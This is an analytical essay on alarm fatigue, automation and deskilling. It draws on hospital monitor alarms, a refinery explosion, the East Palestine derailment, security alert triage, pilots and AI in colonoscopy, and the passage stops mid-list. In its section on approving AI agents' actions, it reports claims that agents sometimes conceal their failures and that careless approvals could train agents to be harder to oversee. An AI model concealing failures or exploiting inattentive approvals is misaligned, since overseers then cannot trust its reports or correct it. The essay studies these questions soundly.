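Bedside monitors give alerts far more often than a sepsis model does. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in March 2013 for 461 patients in the 77 adult intensive-care beds of a San Francisco hospital. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from those two beds about every four minutes, as well as alarms from neighbouring beds.

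Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types against all the recorded traces and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeats registered weakly on most electrode readings, set off 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

The share of alarms that were false varied widely by type. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. A nurse who trusted every alarm equally would trust some types far too much and others far too little.

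Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The researchers set aside one patient whose implanted device had ended 334 episodes by itself. That left 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 lasted at least thirty seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

Researchers describe an alarm as "actionable" if it requires a response, but they define the response in different ways. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, from a German project to label intensive-care alarms by computer, counts only interventions against the patient's deterioration, such as a change of drug dose or more breathing support. Assessing the patient does not count. By that definition, a nurse who goes to the bedside, sees that the patient is stable and leaves has answered a non-actionable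 alarm, even if the visit was worth making. Low figures for actionable alarms therefore somewhat exaggerate how much effort is wasted.

Some excess alarms result from the monitor's settings rather than from poor detection. One San Francisco patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message.

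Newer counts show that the problem persists, although different equipment and settings make the totals hard to compare. Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, logged about 122 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary intensive-care units in Berlin in the winter of 2020–21, and 151 in two units set up for the pandemic. They could not include ventilator alarms, and other bedside machines kept no central record. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted thirty seconds or less. Most of those would end before a nurse could reach the bed. A short delay before each alarm would remove many of them, but it would also postpone the important ones.

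It is harder to show that this noise harms patients. Drew and colleagues recount a death at a prominent US hospital that became public in 2010. The monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023. About 85% were technical alarms, caused by problems such as a loose sensor. Staff took longer to confirm clinical alarms in hours when more alarms sounded. The median time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for clinical alarms that the monitors classed as level 1, and by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms for level 2. The busiest afternoon hours had about 250 more technical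 alarms than the quietest hour before dawn. At those rates, the difference would add two seconds to the median time to confirm a level 1 alarm and 52 seconds for a level 2 alarm.

Staff in those departments seem to have prioritised some alarms over others, as people do when short of time. The figures cannot show whether they had also become desensitised, because staff are usually busier with patients when there are more alarms, and a nurse who is busy with a patient will respond slowly however seriously she takes the alarm. Questionnaire results are no clearer. In Berlin, nurses and physicians in the pandemic units reported somewhat more alarm fatigue than their colleagues in ordinary units, but there was no significant difference between the units when all staff were included, among them students and nurses borrowed from general wards.

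### A steady excess and a sudden flood

Daily totals leave out when the alerts arrive. An operator's load can be written as

ρ = (alerts per minute) × (minutes needed for each)

If ρ stays above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the shift lasts. This is a steady excess, and only more people, fewer alerts or quicker checks will cure it. Below 1 the operator can keep up on average, but alerts bunch together and some have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes t minutes, the average wait is

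ρ × t / (2 × (1 − ρ))

If alerts arrive at random and each takes one operator two minutes to check, the average wait before a check begins is one minute when the operator is busy half the time, five minutes at 83% and nineteen minutes at 95%. Staffing a desk so that nobody is ever idle therefore means that urgent alerts will wait.

In an alarm flood, many alerts come within minutes of one another, often because a single fault has upset many measurements at once. Wunderlich and colleagues define a flood as ten or more audible alarms in ten minutes, which is close to the definition in industrial standards for alarm management. By that measure, each occupied bed had 1.7 to 2.7 floods a day. The PPV is of little use here, because the operator can fail to work out what is wrong even when every alarm in the flood is true.

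Operators seem to have faced more alarms than they could examine at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning, and the staff tried to keep part of it running. A valve was shut although the control system indicated that it was open, so liquid built up. The explosion came about five hours after the first disturbance. According to guidance on alarm handling that Britain's safety regulator later published, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for even a skilled operator to examine them.

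In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator (the Health and Safety Executive) reports that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective and that the control-room screens gave them no overview of the process. It also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarms obscured information that might have helped the operators stop the accident, although they did not cause it. An overview of what was flowing in and out would have helped the operators more than a more accurate alarm on any single vessel.

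### The alert that nobody saw at East Palestine

At the freight railway Norfolk Southern, one analyst working from home watched the alerts from trackside detectors across the entire network. The detectors measured the temperature of passing wheel bearings, because an overheated bearing can seize and derail a train. The analyst on duty on the evening of 3 February 2023 told investigators that the job meant tracking roughly 300 alerts in a twelve-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes, according to WFMJ's *Norfolk Southern worker says he was simultaneously managing other trains*. If each alert took two minutes to handle (an assumption, since the investigators' documents don't give a figure), the analyst would have been busy 83% of the time and an alert would have waited five minutes on average. The job had no formal breaks, and PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride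 tanks* reports that the analyst would run to get lunch and hurry back.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024) describes what the desk received that evening. When a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the surrounding air, detectors sent a critical alert to the desk and directly to the train's crew. Less severe readings sent a "non-critical" alert only to the desk.

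| Time | Place in Ohio | Bearing, above air temperature | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical alert to the desk |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical alert to the desk and, at 8:53, to the crew |
| 8:54 pm | East Palestine | – | 38 cars derailed |

A security camera near the track at Salem filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing, but the railway had no access to the footage. The analyst was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains and did not notice the new one. The burning chemicals later forced about 2,100 residents to leave their homes for five days.

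The Federal Railroad Administration says that having only one analyst on duty may have contributed to the derailment. Under the desk's rules for this kind of alert, the analyst had to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and e-mail the operations centre. The rules set no deadline and did not require anyone to stop the train. The analyst's workload explains why the alert went unseen, but an analyst who saw it at once could have followed every rule and let the train run on. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* stresses the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors. The next detector after Salem was 19 miles away.

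The ranking of alerts also mattered. The analyst was right to attend to the critical ones first, as the desk's categories implied. Those categories gave more weight to a bearing's temperature at one detector than to how fast it was heating, and this bearing had risen 65°F in 26 minutes. The railway could have treated such a rise as critical, but that would have meant more critical alerts for a desk that already had three at once. PBS reports that Norfolk Southern has since put two people on duty and was trying for three.

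### Security alerts and software that sorts them

Companies that defend computer networks have a similar desk, the security operations centre, where analysts check alerts for signs of an intrusion. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an average of 4,484 alerts a day per team, of which 67% get no attention and 83% are false. These 2023 figures come from Vectra AI, a company that sells products for handling alerts, and are based on what security staff reported.

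In 2022, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic published a study of what practitioners mean by "false" alerts, based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. Its title includes the phrase "99% False Positives", which reflects practitioners' perceptions rather than a measured rate. Many of the alerts they complained about were technically correct. The software had detected what it was looking for, such as an unusual login, but there was an innocent explanation, such as an employee on a business trip. Better detection of unusual logins would not remove these alerts, because ruling them out takes knowledge of the organisation that analysts often have and the software does not.

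Conklin and colleagues accept that analysts act rationally when they learn to ignore a class of alert that harmless local activity explains. They also give a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong, in which a sailor aboard a submarine watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand connected devices. A warning about a hidden intruder would appear in the same list as old printer software and faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, and some entries would never clear. The sailor would learn to ignore the display, which is reasonable for the printer alerts, and would then miss the warning about the intruder.

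AI now does some of the sorting. Suppose a program closes 90% of the false alerts among the 509 and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. About 58 remain, 15% of them true, and an operator can examine them all in under two hours. The operator finds 8.6 real events in a shift instead of 4.5, even though the program discards about one real event that no person will look at. The operator is no longer overloaded but now relies on the program to close the right alerts. This is better only while the program's mistakes stay rare. If they become more common, the operator will not be able to tell from the alerts that still arrive.

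There is little evidence from working centres. Conklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study as the only one that has followed analysts working with language models in a live centre over time. It found that analysts used the models to make sense of evidence and gather context rather than to reach a final decision. The submarine paper proposes software that estimates how busy the crew is from the ship's depth, manoeuvres and nearby traffic, then shows fewer low-value alerts at demanding moments. The paper does not test whether these signals predict how well people review alerts. It also acknowledges that hiding more alerts when the crew is busy could get them used to approving whatever remains.

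### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents now face a stream of permission requests. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and many of them ask the user before taking a risky step. The requests resemble alerts, except that the agent usually waits for an answer, so the user sets the pace. But the user also wants the task finished and can resume it with a single keystroke. If nearly every request is harmless, the user encounters real problems as rarely as a baggage screener does, and has a stronger reason to approve requests without examining them.

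Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people face more alerts than they can examine and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue more broadly that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. This is a position paper, and the kind of support varies from claim to claim.

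| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests lead users to approve without attention | Companies' and practitioners' accounts; no approval rates |
| Developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes | A 2026 study of developers at work |
| Agents sometimes conceal their failures | Experiments by other researchers |
| Overseeing agents erodes the overseer's abilities | Inference from research on other automation and other uses of AI |
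| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Argument |

Measured approval rates come mainly from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in how people interpret them. In a 2026 post introducing an automatic alternative to permission requests, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the requests. That rate alone cannot show fatigue, because if 93% of the requests deserved approval, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93%, and so would a distracted user who refused 7% at random and therefore let through 93% of the harmful actions. To tell the two apart, someone would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of the planted requests users refused.

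Another Anthropic study from 2026 suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Experienced users let the agent run without asking permission in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Yet they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening, which would be a sensible response to a stream of mostly harmless requests. They may also have been giving the agent harder work that needed more correction. Neither figure shows whether they stopped the actions that most needed stopping.

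Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that following a long plan as it unfolds is much more demanding. The contrast is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. They may stop examining each request and watch for signs of trouble instead, and Anthropic's figures offer tentative evidence of this. As with any machine that usually works, the question is then whether people can spot those signs.

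Mitchell and colleagues' most original claim concerns a feedback loop. Developers commonly train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether they approved what the system did. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans. These are easier to approve without thought, so users will then scrutinise even less, even if nobody intends this. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and offer no measurements of an agent changing in this way. The loop also depends on developers taking approvals at face value. A developer who checked a sample of approved actions for actual harm would weaken it by catching some careless approvals before they shaped training.

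## Do operators lose the skills they need when the machine fails?

An operator who spots the right alert in time must still know what to do about it. Bainbridge expected this ability to fade in people who only watch. Deskilling can take three forms. An expert's skill can fade because a machine now does the work. A novice who learns the job with a machine's help may never acquire the skill. An employer can also take the skilled part out of the job. The American writer Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers do this by separating the planning of work from its execution, in order to control labour and make it cheaper. Zuboff's research, which included the pulp mill operators, found more mixed effects, because the computers also produced new information that took skill to interpret.

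Each kind of loss requires different evidence. To show that experts' skills have faded, researchers must test the same people before and after a period of automation, or compare people with different amounts of practice. To show that novices have failed to learn, they need a comparison group that trained without the machine. An employer can also reduce the skill a job requires while its workers can all still do the work by hand, so performance tests would not reveal the change.

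### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots fly often but do little of the flying themselves. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, examined how this affects the skills they once had. The study's prediction came from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

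Casner's team tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, in a simulator at NASA. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer's route for reference.

The pilots' handling of the aircraft held up well. Flying the arrival without autopilot or flight director, they went off course once in 48 opportunities, missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots seven times and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet five times. Partial automation caused more trouble than none in one phase of flight, the missed approach, when the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Pilots got the speed wrong on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle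 on, but on only 2 of 32 when they flew without these aids.

The thinking skills needed for manual flight had held up less well. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach without the flight computer, which normally works out the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
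| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed all three phases without such an error. The others still remembered how to work the radio equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next, all of which the computer usually did for them.

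The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of failures. Pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not then compare the faulty instrument with the working ones. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. One failure made all the airspeed readings false, similar to the failure that began the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 set it off at least four times.

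Pilots who reported practising such puzzles in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would not teach pilots to reason about an unfamiliar one.

It is harder to say how much of this is lost skill, because the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores. All 16 recalled plenty of early training in radio navigation, so they had probably once been better at it. Three did not recall much early training in interpreting puzzling instrument readings, and they may never have been good at diagnosing failures. The pilots were also volunteers, who may have been more confident in their flying than their colleagues.

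To see whether inattention had contributed, Casner and colleagues had an experimenter ask the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors, and how often their thoughts strayed accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills in use when they actively follow what the automation is doing, but not when they let their minds wander. This is plausible, but easily distracted people might make more errors in the simulator regardless of how they had spent the previous ten years.

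Other studies suggest that handling skills erode too, at least among pilots who seldom land an aircraft. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a large European airline. The airline scheduled nearly all of them at random, which largely avoided the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. On average, the captains had made 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6. After the autopilot failed during a simulated approach to Munich, seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits allowed in a pilot licensing test.

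The captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school much earlier and were flying a different type of Airbus. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, solved part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Short-haul captains have long experience and plenty of recent practice, which made it possible to separate the effects of experience and practice. Fleet was the best predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots were less precise. Recent practice mattered significantly more than time since flight school or total flying experience.

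These results are compatible with Casner's. His team counted fairly large errors, such as a course needle at the very end of its scale, whereas the two German studies measured how precisely pilots followed a landing beam. Pilots may lose fine control well before they make such large errors. The German results are stronger evidence that skills fade from lack of practice than that automation itself erodes them. Both fleets use autopilots, and long-haul pilots get less practice partly because a long flight has only one landing. A pilot who flew as few landings in an aircraft without automation might become rusty too.

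The handling skills that pilots retained were ones they had practised thoroughly before automation took over. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots receive less training in basic flying. Bainbridge reported the same concern about process plants.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a physician called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removing them. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In pooled results from 20 randomised trials, these systems raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

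Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happens when endoscopists work without the AI's marks again. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give people time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in the profession.

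Before they had the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI.

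The measurable fall was in the detection of less advanced growths. The endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection of the most dangerous growths.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because

observed change = effect of exposure to AI + effect of everything else that changed + chance

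Statistical adjustment can account only for the effects of other changes that were recorded. For example, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The later period also fell in winter, and the centres seem to have become much busier. They contributed 795 eligible colonoscopies from before they introduced AI and 1,382 from after, with and without AI, over periods of similar length. Endoscopists who are short of time may inspect the bowel less thoroughly whether or not they have ever used AI.

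The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Scimex's *AI assistance for colonoscopies linked to health professionals' skill loss* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for AI-assisted examinations, lower than the endoscopists had achieved unaided a few months earlier. If AI normally adds several percentage points, something may have been reducing detection whether or not the AI was on. The fall in unaided skill could be the cause, since endoscopists using AI still have to point the camera at the right places. But a heavier workload or a change in the patients would produce the same pattern.

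The study would have been far more informative if it had included similar clinics that had not adopted AI. Researchers could then have subtracted the change at those clinics from the change at the four centres to remove any seasonal or national trend. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, argues that if using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, trials that compare the same people with and without AI may overstate its benefit, because their unaided performance no longer represents normal practice.

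Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Romańczyk suggested that overreliance was partly to blame, according to Fortune (2025). Endoscopists used to a machine marking growths might look less carefully when it is off, even if they could still find as many when they tried. This lapse in attention might disappear once they knew about it, whereas lost ability would take practice to restore. Testing the endoscopists on recorded examinations, while strongly encouraging them to find every growth, would help to separate the two explanations.

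Longer studies have not found the same decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They excluded examinations by novices and analysed 4,712 patients, pairing each patient examined with AI with one examined without it who had similar recorded characteristics. For each group of endoscopists, they kept a running total of how far results departed from what they expected, which reveals small but lasting changes.

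Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived maintained a higher detection rate there, and the others showed no significant change. The researchers thought the better endoscopists might have learned from the AI, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the result a reassuring signal.

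This reassurance is limited because the same endoscopists worked in rooms with and without AI. The study therefore had no group that never used AI, and three years of general improvement could have hidden a small loss of skill. The patients were also imperfectly matched. *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges that endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. Because these were large growths that AI would have done little to help anyone see, the reply concludes that the two groups probably differed in unrecorded ways. It says that only large, long-term studies can settle whether AI-supported colonoscopy improves patients' outcomes.

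In the newest study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
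|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but after its removal neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group's apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists neither gained lasting skill from using the AI nor lost any.

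This is better evidence against a large loss than against a small one. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval includes a 24% fall in the odds of detection, which would have lowered the rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The design also has the Polish study's main weakness, since every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order and no group worked without AI throughout.

The two studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. AI helps most with small growths, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which the gain was concentrated in adenomas under 10 mm. A loss of skill might therefore appear first in small growths, and a count that omits polyps smaller than 5 mm would miss some of it. The Polish study found no drop in advanced adenomas either, so the two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

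| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endoscopists** | 19, all experienced | Novices excluded | 13, seven of them inexperienced |
| **Use of AI** | On for some days, off for others | In half of the rooms | On for one phase, then removed |
| **Duration** | About six months | Three years | Three and a half years |
| **What counted** | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
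| **Detection without AI** | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI "does not establish how large or lasting such effects are". This is fair for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but two longer studies did not find a similar fall, and none of the three studies can isolate the effect of AI.

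We have less evidence about people who learn with AI from the start, since even the inexperienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 colonoscopies without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to others who had trained conventionally, and reports that AI training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI prevented novices from learning, but the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

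### Why a better machine can leave people less prepared

Even if practice keeps skills from fading, an organisation may have good reason to let practice lapse. Gan and Gan (2026) explain why with a mathematical model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In the model, people and an automatic checker that sometimes fails both look for errors in the same work, such as changes to important software.

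The model uses d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add up to the squared d′ of the combined evidence.

d′² = what untrained people can see + the staff's skill + the checker's contribution

Untrained people contribute 0.25. If the staff accept false alarms on 5% of the sound work, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where d′ is their skill and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. The table applies this formula to staff whose skill rises from 2 to 3.

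| Checker's contribution | Errors detected with skill of 2 | Errors detected with skill of 3 | Extra errors caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the checker has failed) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 120 |
| 2.25 (the weakest checker) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 75 |
| 16 (the best checker) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 1 |

Improving operators' skill helps most when the checker has failed. The same improvement lets them catch 75 more errors in every thousand when they work with the weakest checker, but only about one more with the best, because so few errors remain.

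In the model, operators also lose some skill in each period, and practice and training restore it after a delay. Practice slows the work because people are slower by hand than the machine. The organisation weighs this lost time against the harm that the extra skill would prevent. When the checker improves, practice prevents less harm on ordinary days, so the organisation schedules less of it, and skill declines until the next failure.

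Gan and Gan ran the model for three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each had gone a long time without a failure.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
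| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker detects almost all errors while the checker works, but misses nearly 80% of them when the checker fails. People with no special training would miss 87%. The organisation regains most of its lost detection rate within ten periods because it starts rebuilding skill at once.

In the model, nobody is complacent, managers foresee the loss of skill, and the organisation bears the full harm of every error it misses. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%, so the better checker is worth having. Its disadvantage is concentrated in the interruptions, when the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. If managers can pass some of the harm on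 to others, they keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

Retraining people after a failure does not solve this, because errors keep arriving before the training takes effect. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and cannot benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. They must make the first four decisions with the skill they already have. A starting level of 1 would fall to 0.73 by the fourth decision, so they need to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

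The organisation can also protect itself by keeping a second checker, postponing decisions until the first one works again, or telling staff to flag more doubtful cases. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work during an interruption instead of 5%, its initial detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill, but someone has to deal with the extra false alarms.

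These percentages come from a model, not from measurements of any workplace. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the quality of the checkers, and different choices would give different percentages. The model's "period" also has no fixed length. The direction of the result depends less on these choices, but it assumes that the checker substitutes for human skill. Some tools instead make an expert more valuable, for instance by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could give an organisation more reason to invest in people.

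An employer could find out which case applies by testing staff with and without the checker on work that contains known errors. If the checker improves the performance of skilled staff more than that of others, it may not be a substitute for skill. Such tests have to be fairly large. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is precise enough to show that staff are far below a demanding target, but not to detect the loss of skill from one period to the next.

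Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study as the closest observation to what their model describes, though they acknowledge that it does not isolate the mechanism. The study fits the mechanism rather poorly. Its endoscopists did 795 colonoscopies without AI before the change and at least 648 after it, so their unaided practice fell by less than a fifth, and only for about three months. It would be surprising if so small a reduction had erased that much skill in people with decades of experience. The long-haul pilots are better evidence for the link between practice and skill, but not for the claim that a better machine leads an employer to cut practice. Testing that claim would require following organisations as they adopt better checkers and recording both how much unaided work their staff still do and how well they do it.

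### When automation changes which skills a job needs

Employers may also use automation to give people a different job, which can need more skill than the old one or less. In *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work*, Amaya and Holweg found both outcomes at one multinational energy firm, which they call ACME. They studied the firm for two years and conducted 55 interviews with staff about projects in auditing, maintenance, drilling and business services.

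ACME's drilling engineers used an algorithm to calibrate a "mini frac", one of their hardest tasks. A mini frac is a small trial fracture that shows how the rock around an offshore well will behave before the main treatment. A mistake can cost millions of dollars, and previously only a small group of experts felt comfortable designing the treatments. The algorithm tries many combinations of settings until its prediction matches the pressure in the well, and an expert then approves or adjusts the result. Senior staff said less experienced engineers could now do this work, and one called the automation "a crutch" for juniors who were still making the key decisions.

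This is evidence that algorithms can let a wider range of people do skilled work, but weaker evidence that they make those people more skilled. Nobody tested the junior engineers without the algorithm, and the favourable accounts came from colleagues involved in the project. Amaya and Holweg also found that engineers had lost the chance to learn from the task. They could no longer connect a change in the settings with a change in pressure, because the algorithm's choices came without explanation. ACME responded by building simulations in which engineers could vary the settings and see the effect.

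The maintenance department made no such provision. One employee had spent about four days compiling each weekly schedule from manuals, fault reports and conversations with colleagues. After a program took over the calculation, maintenance workers admitted they no longer understood how to produce a schedule without it. Some worried they would be "clueless", in the researchers' word, if the one person experienced in running the program left. ACME had automated a single task and assumed that nobody needed to learn from doing it any more. The company more often rethought how people would learn when it redesigned a whole process, perhaps because the disruption was too large to ignore.

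Another of ACME's changes closely resembles what Braverman described. Engineers there spoke of "separating hand and brain." Specialists who designed fracturing treatments moved to remote control rooms, while other people did the physical work at the well. Sensors sent data from the well to the control rooms, and the company used the data to train software that imitated the specialists' decisions. Dividing the job had made the specialists' part easier to automate. The specialists kept their expertise, at least at first, but they had less contact with the wells where they had developed it.

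Automation can also increase the skill a job demands without the employer noticing. *Of chips and men* (Blanc-Brude and Défelix, 2021) studied a highly automated computer chip factory, drawing on observations of 33 people at work and 33 interviews. Robots carried the silicon wafers between machines, and software chose which batch to process next. The operators spent much of their time on problems the automation could not resolve. They compared conflicting information from about twenty tools, worked out which alarms were real, and found the right person to release a blocked batch. The operators estimated that such problems took up two-thirds of their workload, while management estimated 10% to 15%.

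Their official job description mostly listed rules and left out much of this judgement. Some operators enjoyed the variety and the chance to learn. Others felt they had come to depend on the machines, and said the factory had lost knowledge as experienced people left. Management was planning to move some operators to a remote control room, where they would specialise in anomalies with the help of a new monitoring tool. Few operators supported the plan. Many feared losing contact with the colleagues whose information they needed to judge what was wrong.

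## When does an operator become a sensor for the machine?

An operator in a remote control room, like the one the chip factory was planning, can still be very useful to a machine, because a person can often settle in seconds what software finds ambiguous. But the job may shrink to supplying those answers, and the operator then works as a kind of sensor. It is hard to tell when this has happened, since nearly every operator answers some questions that a machine raises. Four questions help to show how far a job has gone:

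1. Who frames the question that the person answers?
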